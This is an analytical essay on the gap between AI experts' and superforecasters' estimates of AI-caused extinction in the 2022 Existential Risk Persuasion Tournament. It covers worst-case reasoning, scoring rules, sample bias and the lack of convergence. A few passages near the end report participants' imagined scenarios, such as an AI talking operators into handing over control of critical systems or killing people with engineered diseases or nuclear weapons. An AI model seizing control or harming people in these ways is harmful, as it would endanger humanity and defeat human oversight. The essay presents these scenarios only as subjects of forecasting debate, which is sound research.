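# Why AI experts and superforecasters disagree about extinction: worst-case reasoning or missing information

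## The disagreement and three explanations of it

In a 2022 tournament, the median expert on artificial intelligence (AI) gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran the tournament from June to October.

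The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited the domain experts for their knowledge of AI, of biological, nuclear or climate risk, or of threats to humanity's survival in general, and the superforecasters for their accuracy. The 3% is the median forecast of the AI experts. In announcing *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the tournament report, FRI credited each group with a "distinctive" claim to knowledge about the future, yet the two groups' forecasts differ widely.

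There are three main explanations. The experts may reason from the worst that could happen, which would raise their probability estimates. The superforecasters may have lacked information that the experts had. Or the two groups may start from different assumptions about how the world changes and which arguments to trust, and so draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In April and May 2023, FRI returned to the question with 22 people who disagreed strongly, 11 in a "concerned" group and 11 in a "skeptic" group, and asked them to spend eight weeks looking for the source of the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes that study.

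### What a superforecaster's record covers

The word "superforecaster" goes back to a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for events with a fixed deadline, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that occurred scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. A low average over many questions is hard to get by luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, credits the tournament with showing that systematic tracking can identify people who do substantially better than the baselines.

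Later evidence supports the reputation, within limits. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, summarises the literature as follows: superforecasters are rare, they consistently beat even the pooled forecast of a crowd, and specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field. But skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. (Usage also varies. Some recent research on AI forecasting applies the word to the pooled forecast of a group of professionals, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. In the 2022 tournament it meant individuals.)

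The more important limit is time, because most of the evidence on this kind of forecasting concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research established the field, and his colleagues found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat a simple extrapolation of past rates on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting up to two years ahead. The forecasts of extinction by 2100 covered 78 years, and nobody knows how accurate forecasts are over that long a period.

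Scoring the forecasts can't help much either. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecast of 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% will get about 0.00001, a negligible difference. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score them. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback", in which good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments fit it badly.

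Superforecasters' record is therefore a reason to take them seriously, but it does not settle who is right about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 domain experts on the grounds that comparing the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk takes knowledge that generalists lack. It also acknowledges that these experts' probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

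### Possibilistic reasoning

Possibilistic reasoning starts from the worst that could happen instead of from how likely it is. The American sociologist Lee Clarke wrote the main defence of it. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) observed that the usual view holds it irrational to worry about improbable events such as a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, and that modern people have come to equate that view with reason itself. Worst-case thinking "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". It begins with questions such as what happens if the power grid goes down for six months, or how many people might die if a chemical plant explodes.

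Clarke's book grants that people need probabilistic thinking and objects only to focusing on probabilities so much that people forget the possibilities. In the Chicago Distribution Center's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke spoke of using one to "balance" the other and gave two everyday examples. Airline passengers board because they know that a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know what follows if something goes badly wrong at thirty thousand feet, and it is reasonable for them to keep both facts in mind. People who buy life insurance do not expect to die today, but we would call them irresponsible if they went without it.

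A later article by Clarke, *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), adds that large disasters do not provide a distribution of events anywhere near a normal curve, so there is little basis for calculating a meaningful probability. Clarke still kept the claim modest, writing that possibilistic thinking highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood".

In the insurance example, someone who reasons from probabilities would buy the same policy, because a small chance of death multiplied by a very large loss to the family justifies it. The insurer sets the premium from mortality tables, and the buyer need not think death more likely than the tables indicate. The statistical argument goes further, because if there is no usable distribution for a disaster, any number attached to it may have little basis. Someone who fully accepted this would decline to answer a question about extinction by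 2100. The experts in the tournament did answer, so their estimates cannot express pure possibilism.

Clarke also criticized the other side's reliance on probabilities, writing that "if we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, then risks look safe." *Probability/Possibility* (2005), a blog post about the book, explains that this can happen because people tend to round a very low probability down to "not at all", although some member of a large class of such events may well occur. With a hundred independent hazards at 1% each, the chance that at least one strikes is about 63%. Superforecasters could make this error and experts could make the opposite one, so a gap between the two groups does not show which is wrong.

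Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, sharply criticized possibilistic reasoning in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009). He argued that Western societies were moving from calculating risks to imagining them, and blamed growing pessimism about whether anyone can know the future. When people believe that the worst dangers are "unknown unknowns", missing evidence no longer reassures them. Furedi's main political example is the Iraq war. Asked about evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons, Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. President Bush said that America could not wait for final proof and had "every reason to assume the worst". The security specialist Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), arguing that people who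 cannot wait for proof of a threat act as if the threat were imminent.

### Acting on the worst case and believing in it

Furedi's article combines two habits that should be kept distinct. The first is possibilism in the decision sense, which means acting on the worst case whatever its probability. Some policy-makers, Furedi wrote, hold that the dangers are so overwhelming that they must do this without waiting for the information needed to weigh up probabilities. The second is possibilism in the belief sense, in which a vivid worst case raises the probability that a person states. Furedi observed that in a culture of fear, "what can possibly go wrong is equated with what is likely to happen".

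Furedi's longest case study, the millennium bug, contains both. In the late 1990s experts warned that computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, predicted that 30% of companies worldwide would suffer a critical software failure. That is a statement about likelihood, and if fear inflated it, the fault lay in belief. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, announced that it would not insure any ship without a certificate that its systems were ready. An underwriter could adopt that rule while thinking that nearly every ship would be fine. (The case is weaker evidence of exaggeration than Furedi supposes. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and a quiet New Year is what one would expect both if the threat was never serious and if the repairs worked.)

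Only the belief sense can explain a gap in stated probabilities. Suppose a government must decide whether to require developers to pass a safety test before they release a powerful AI system, which would delay each release by a year. One adviser, Anna, puts the chance that an untested system will cause extinction at 0.1%, and another, Ben, puts it at 20%. Both follow the strict worst-case rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. Assuming the test works, the worst outcome with it is a lost year and the worst outcome without it is extinction, so both advisers vote for the test. The rule does not use probabilities, so it cannot explain why their estimates differ.

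They could also have reached the same vote by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. If both regard extinction as 10,000 times as bad as a year's delay, the test is worth a year's delay whenever the chance of extinction without it exceeds 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Anna's estimate is ten times that threshold and Ben's is two thousand times. So if someone wants strong precautions, we can infer little about how likely they think extinction is, or even about whether they reason possibilistically.

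Some members of the skeptic group in FRI's follow-up study reasoned in much this way. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". Another remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The first skeptic was applying a threshold rather than ignoring probability, since they would presumably not ask for the same policy at one in a billion. Still, these remarks show that people who give low estimates can also be willing to act on an unlikely catastrophe.

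Worst-case reasoning in the decision sense could affect the numbers only indirectly. Focusing on the worst case might change what a forecaster believes, which is the belief sense again. Or a forecaster who wants governments to act might report a higher figure than they believe. That would be advocacy rather than an error of judgment, and readers could not detect it from the figure alone.

### What each explanation predicts

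If the belief sense accounts for the experts' estimates, those estimates should change little in response to evidence about likelihood. On Furedi's account, people who fear an unknown threat do not treat a lack of evidence for it as a reason to doubt it. News that made a catastrophe less probable, such as years of progress without any dangerous behaviour, should therefore barely lower the estimates, because the worst case would be as easy to imagine as before. Furedi found the same habit in responses to terrorism, pandemics, computer failures and environmental damage, so an expert who has it should also give unusually high probabilities to nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI disasters that fall short of extinction. High estimates for all of these would be some evidence of the habit but would not prove it, since the world may really be that dangerous.

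If missing information explains the disagreement, the gap should shrink once people share what they know. After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never digested the main arguments for AI risk, while others suspected that the experts had spent too much time among people who agreed with them. Long, serious discussion should help in either case. The superforecasters' estimates should rise toward the experts' if they had missed something, and the experts' should fall if they had not heard good objections. Some survey evidence supports the suspicion about missing arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But this correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to study its dangers.

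Some of the missing information may not exist yet. Two people may disagree about the risk of disaster by 2100 because they expect different things of AI by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI that can write code to improve itself. If the groups differ only over when such AI will arrive, they should give similar probabilities of disaster when both assume it already exists.

If the groups start from different assumptions, each side should be able to state the other's case accurately and still disagree with it. Neither side need be making a mistake. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing evidence equal their earlier odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 20%, and both learn something that is five times as likely if AI is heading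 for catastrophe as if it is not. Anna moves to about 0.5% and Ben to about 56%. Both interpreted the evidence the same way and updated correctly, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 55. Anna would need to see evidence about 250 times as likely, rather than five, to reach Ben's original 20%.

The starting figures usually depend on a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses for a first estimate. One person may look to earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and another to species that met a more capable competitor. People may also differ over how much weight a long theoretical argument can bear, and so disagree about whether a given piece of evidence deserves the factor of five. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and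 moral ones. Two people who differ only in their moral premises may want different policies, but they have no reason to give different probabilities for the same event.

Worst-case reasoning and different starting assumptions are the hardest explanations to separate, because under either one the experts may end a long discussion roughly where they began. Two signs could tell them apart. Someone who starts from unusual assumptions but updates well can name observations that would lower their estimate, and lowers it when those observations arrive. They may also be alarmed about AI without being unusually worried about other dangers. Someone whose estimate rests on a vivid worst case should find it hard to name any such observation, and should be alarmed about many dangers besides AI.

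## The 2022 tournament and its estimates

FRI called its event the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. Ezra Karger, an economist and a research director at FRI, described how it began in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the summer of 2021, Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run a large tournament on threats to humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, with its much-cited table of his own risk estimates, and the COVID-19 pandemic had drawn attention to one of those risks. Karger and Tetlock found other people's personal estimates and a few surveys about single risks, but no study that had asked a large group the same questions about all the main risks.

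The older estimates were also hard to compare, because writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from a nuisance to the end of humanity. The organisers therefore spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. They counted any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction.

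### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute's summary of the biological results lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count must be right, since 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

Tetlock's earlier tournaments had already identified the superforecasters, and the organisers wrote to many of them personally. To find experts, they approached people at universities, companies and think tanks, asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and advertised on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people regard AI as a leading threat. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted them by publication record and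 work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI wanted the mix of experts to match the mix of questions, so AI specialists outnumbered the others. About 30 of them answered the main AI questions, and there were about ten nuclear specialists. The organisers offered between $2,000 and $10,000 for at least three hours a week over three to four months.

### Four stages

In the first stage, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. In the second, they joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, with experts from all fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. The third stage merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022.

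Everyone forecast the risks of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection from 45 questions with shorter deadlines or narrower subjects, and some answered all 45. At every stage the organisers asked for reasons as well as numbers, and the participants wrote more than five million words of argument. The organisers paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful.

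The quality of the arguments varied. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts based a forecast on Ord's book, and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Such exchanges were unproductive. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate changed their forecast.

### Rewarding a forecast about 2100

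Forecasts for 2024 and 2030 posed no special difficulty. FRI set aside grant money to pay bonuses in those years under a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. Under the Brier score, for example, where lower is better, someone who believes that an event has probability p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the expected score.

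For questions with deadlines after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, because few people would think harder now for a small payment in 2100. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and domain experts. FRI could check those predictions immediately, so it rewarded people for getting them right.

The method relies on choosing a suitable group to predict. If a participant expects the superforecasters to weigh the available evidence carefully, the best guess at their answer is also a good guess at the truth, and working it out takes the same effort as working on the question itself. Karger acknowledged that predicting the answer of a random passer-by in New York would not have this effect, because the sensible prediction for a stranger facing a difficult question might be 50%.

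Karger and colleagues found some experimental support for rewarding forecasters for how well they predict the answers of a superforecaster panel. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them forecasting questions that would soon resolve. The first group was unpaid, the second was paid for accuracy against the real outcomes, and the third was paid for accuracy in predicting the panel's answers. Both paid groups did better than the unpaid one, by about the same amount. Because the questions were short-range, the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for events 78 years away.

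Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect an error that the whole target group shares. A participant who correctly puts AI extinction at 20%, but knows that most superforecasters put it below 1%, must predict that low figure to earn the bonus and gets no reward for their own forecast. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised. But according to Karger, the bonus depended on predicting other people's forecasts, and the report's main figures are participants' own beliefs, which carried no such reward.

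### The estimates

The figures below are group medians for 2100. The expert figures for each risk come from specialists in that field, where FRI had them, and the totals come from experts of all kinds.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
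| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.0043% | about 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for most risks, but the two groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control. Superforecasters were slightly more worried about natural pathogens, as Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Karger had thought beforehand that experts might be worse at handling small probabilities and so give higher figures for everything. The agreement on asteroids counts against that, at least for a risk with a usable historical record. The risks on which the two groups differed widely have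 no such record.

In percentage points, the gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI, at about 2.6 points for extinction and 10 for catastrophe. By ratio, it was widest for engineered pathogens, where the biological specialists' estimate was a hundred times the superforecasters'. The pathogen comparison is less reliable than the AI one because FRI asked about pathogens only in separate surveys, without the months of debate. FRI did this because its funders worried that an open discussion of engineered diseases could spread dangerous ideas.

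Whether to compare the estimates by ratio or by percentage points depends on how they will be used. If a government multiplies the probability of extinction by the size of the loss, its result will be eight times as large with the AI experts' figure as with the superforecasters'. If a government wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, it needs to know whether the chance is already below 5%, and the two groups disagree about that too.

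AI specialists estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI, while specialists in the other fields estimated 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. Superforecasters also considered AI the most likely of these three causes of extinction. They put its risk at about five times that of nuclear war, almost the same ratio as between the AI and nuclear specialists' estimates. On AI and nuclear war, the groups disagree much more about the level of risk than about which is greater.

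Superforecasters ranked nuclear war first as a cause of catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13% for AI, but they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to end in extinction. Their AI extinction figure is about 18% of their AI catastrophe figure, while for nuclear war the share is under 2%. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of a conditional probability, but the contrast is large. The AI experts' share for AI is 25%, not far from the superforecasters' 18%, so most of the disagreement about AI extinction is about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all. This is a little surprising, because the participants argued at length about whether AI could kill everyone. Some pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons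 or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

The ratio between the groups' estimates also shrinks sharply as the date gets later. For AI extinction by 2030, experts gave 0.02% and superforecasters 0.0001%, or one in a million, a 200-fold difference. By 2050 the figures were 1.1% and 0.03%, a factor of about 37, and by 2100 the factor was eight. The groups therefore disagree partly about when any disaster would come, with experts placing a much larger share of the risk early.

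Different expectations about progress in AI explain only some of the disagreement about extinction. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined in the question by a long list of capabilities, in 2046. The median superforecaster expected one in 2060, a modest difference. The two groups disagreed more about what such systems would do to the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

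A survey after the tournament helped separate disagreement about when AI will arrive from disagreement about how dangerous it will be. FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their median for human extinction by 2100 to 1%, from 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If the disagreement had been mainly about when AGI would arrive, the two medians should have come close together. The ratio between them fell from about nine to six, but the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. For extinction by 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters gave 3% and experts 7%, a ratio of a little over two. Only 23 AI experts answered, and the survey defined extinction less carefully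 than the tournament had, so these figures are approximate.

The two groups largely agreed on priorities despite disagreeing about probabilities. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. FRI also asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks. Superforecasters who answered this after the tournament put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin but thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

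### How firm the small numbers are

The superforecasters' median for total extinction risk was 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and causes outside human control add up to about 0.47%. This need not be a mistake, because FRI asked about the total separately, medians do not have to add up, and people may have allowed for causes that the tournament did not list. Still, the gap of about half a percentage point is larger than their AI estimate.

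A survey of the public raises a more serious doubt about the estimates. FRI asked several hundred people recruited online about the same risks. Their median estimates were 2% for AI extinction and 5% for extinction from any cause, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then asked the same people again, this time showing them the known odds of eight or ten unlikely events, perhaps including death by lightning. The median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

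The new answers may be no better than the old ones. When the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained, perhaps only to express that extinction was very unlikely. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Commenting on FRI's announcement of the results, an FRI employee expected a weaker effect in the tournament, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of 600, far more than the eightfold gap between the groups. The question format would create that gap only if it affected the two groups differently, but it could easily make both sets of estimates wrong.

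### How little the groups converged

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The main exception was human extinction caused by AI. In the private forecasts at the start, the AI experts' median probability of this by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio fell from 12 to about 8.

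Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts. Important new arguments from the experts should have moved them the other way, although the discussions may have been too poor to convey such arguments. The experts' fall fits better with the idea that they had heard too few objections before the tournament, but Karger was cautious about drawing even that conclusion. The change was statistically significant by a conventional test, but the test assumes that forecasts are independent, and these forecasters had spent months on the same teams. News during those months about growing attention to AI safety could also have reassured the experts.

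Dropout makes the change even harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A group's median can fall because its members change their minds or because its most worried members leave. Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring how views changed, but a smaller one for the final estimates, because the people who stayed had barely changed their estimates and those who left probably would not have changed theirs much either.

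Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who published the results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of convergence puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule. They find it less so if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. This is suggestive, but an unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would produce the same pattern. The failure to converge may also reflect different starting assumptions rather than bad reasoning.

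### People who predicted others well

In both groups, participants who were better at predicting other forecasters' estimates tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, 16 people, had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, which was below the median for all superforecasters and less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. For AI catastrophe, the top fifth of AI experts had a median of 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall.

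If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world, these figures favour the lower estimates. Hadshar notes some evidence for this link on short-range questions, but nobody has established it for long-range ones. The expert result also rests on only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other rather than better judgment.

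Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. This could reflect poor judgment about AI. It could equally come from the common tendency to assume that other people think as we do, which would lower a worried person's score whether or not the worry was justified. Short-range results do not settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on the questions that have resolved and beliefs about existential risk.

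### Objections to the expert sample

Nobody knows whom the experts represent, which is the most obvious weakness of the estimates. Karger calls them a "convenience sample" of people who were willing to spend months on the project. He contrasts them with the respondents to Katja Grace's surveys at the research group AI Impacts, who came from a defined list of computer science authors. FRI has kept participants' institutions and roles confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its AI specialists build machine-learning systems and how many mainly study the dangers. The 3% therefore can't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general.

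The experts may also have chosen their field because they were already worried. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, compared with 9% of superforecasters. FRI recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, where many people are likely to be worried.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement went further, arguing that the experts who took part may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter reasoned that forecasting tournaments are a hobby for superforecasters, and to some extent an identity, but that it is odd for an academic to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The commenter proposed giving all participants personality tests and recruiting a third group of academics from unrelated fields. Either would help to show whether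 the gap came from expertise or from the kind of person who signs up.

Karger answered that selection could also have made the gap FRI measured between experts and superforecasters narrower than the true one. The most worried experts may have declined because they would rather spend their time reducing the risks than estimating them. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they considered the risks negligible and the experts wrong. If they were typical of the superforecasters who declined, those who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

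He was also reassured that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier studies. The resemblance is only partly reassuring, because some of the earlier figures came from people who specialized in existential risk, and they would share whatever bias leads worried people into the field. Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%.

Some participants also complained that others had hardly engaged. One wrote in reply to the announcement that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Their team had a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames, and they would have preferred three to five people. Another doubted that written comments posted at different times were suited to such a complicated subject and wished for calls instead. Karger agreed that the quality was uneven, comparing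 the worst exchanges to two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood, but said that both groups had also produced very good ones. He added that critics can always say participants should have spent more time, but that these participants had spent more than those in any earlier study of the subject. If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

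## The case that worst-case reasoning raises the experts' estimates

The follow-up study gave its debates more structure than the tournament's, with moderators and regular video calls between pairs of opponents. In it, a skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake clearly stated the worst-case explanation. Blake put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2%. The study counted both human extinction and any collapse of population or economy lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophes. Blake did not think the other side's scenarios entirely implausible, but argued that AI could develop in a nearly infinite number of ways and that the concerned group had "a far easier time envisioning futures" that ended in disaster than benign ones. Blake thought that "this bias towards catastrophe" had moved their forecasts away from the actual risk.

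This is a charge of possibilism in the belief sense. Suppose a researcher thinks of ten ways the century could go, finds that four end in extinction, and estimates the risk at 40%. If benign futures seldom come to mind because they are dull, the list will contain too few of them, and the researcher will overestimate the risk without having decided to reason from the worst case.

In the study's closing survey, Blake suggested that the habit came from the concerned spending too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", working through disaster scenarios based on theories that would probably have little bearing on reality. Blake gave the millennium bug as an example, as Furedi had. Another skeptic, Gus, objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". Gus accepted that an AI with a will of its own might have any aim from benevolence to hatred, but thought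 that people who predicted extinction were assuming its motives without reason. Even so, Gus put the chance that such an AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some fellow skeptics would find that high. Other skeptics also accepted that theory showed dangerous behaviour was possible, but denied that it showed such behaviour was likely.

Blake expected the concerned to reply that their own estimates were sound and that Blake was misjudging the risk. Blake admitted that the two sides would find this hard to debate without experiments or an agreed formal model. The difficulty is real, because the same mechanism can also make estimates too low. Someone who finds it hard to picture an unprecedented disaster may underestimate its likelihood for that reason alone.

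### Critics of the published estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the best-known published criticism of these probabilities. They contend that the estimates, whether high or low, have no adequate basis, and call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record of past cases nor a theory to work from.

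Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to Blake when they discuss tournament participants' written reasons. Some participants imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or accidentally killing humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others imagined an AI that looked for resources in space and left people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor regard all this as speculation anyone might offer, and they don't claim that the vividness of the bad scenarios raised the estimates.

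They do think the estimates are probably too high, mainly because of who makes them. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can also signal commitment to the cause. Blake's remark about silos points to the same social pressure, which could raise estimates even if no one had a vivid scenario in mind.

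Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the way forecasters are scored. Under the logarithmic rule, which some forecasting sites use, a person who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They argue that an unsure forecaster therefore does best to report the higher end of their range. But someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report the average, about 5%, and doing so is not biased. Scoring also doesn't explain the gap between the groups. The tournament did not score anyone's own forecasts for 2100, and if people picked up a habit of aiming high from years of scored forecasting, superforecasters would have it more than experts.

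Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record may not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Only about one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those the second forecaster is off by less than a percentage point. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score.

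A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecaster is probably overestimating, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if each probability really were 1%. Researchers could use such a test to find out whether AI experts exaggerate small risks in general, but it wouldn't show whether they exaggerate the risk of extinction.

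Most of this criticism is about how high the estimates are, not about the gap between experts and superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, but they suspect that the superforecasters' estimates are also far too high, because many people in the forecasting community already worry about existential risk. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI development. That may be a fair rule for policy, but examining only upward biases cannot show that the estimates are too high overall. Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) rejects their conclusion and argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful to policymakers.

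Explanations that treat the experts as a single group also have trouble accounting for how widely their estimates vary. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or lower, below the median superforecaster's estimate, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher. If worst-case reasoning raised the estimates, it affected some experts much more than others.

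### How a scenario can raise a probability

Experts and superforecasters both have to rely partly on imagination when they estimate the chance of extinction from AI. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance, but would describe present systems and not the future ones people fear.

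Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, and each group tended to think the winner it had imagined was more likely. The usual explanation is that people who lack good data judge an event by how easily it comes to mind, and repeatedly imagining it makes it come to mind more easily. Researchers who study how AI could go wrong imagine failures often, because their job is to think of them in time to prevent them. Futures in which things go well get less attention because nobody has to prevent them. A researcher could therefore become more worried over the years without learning any new reason to think catastrophe more likely.

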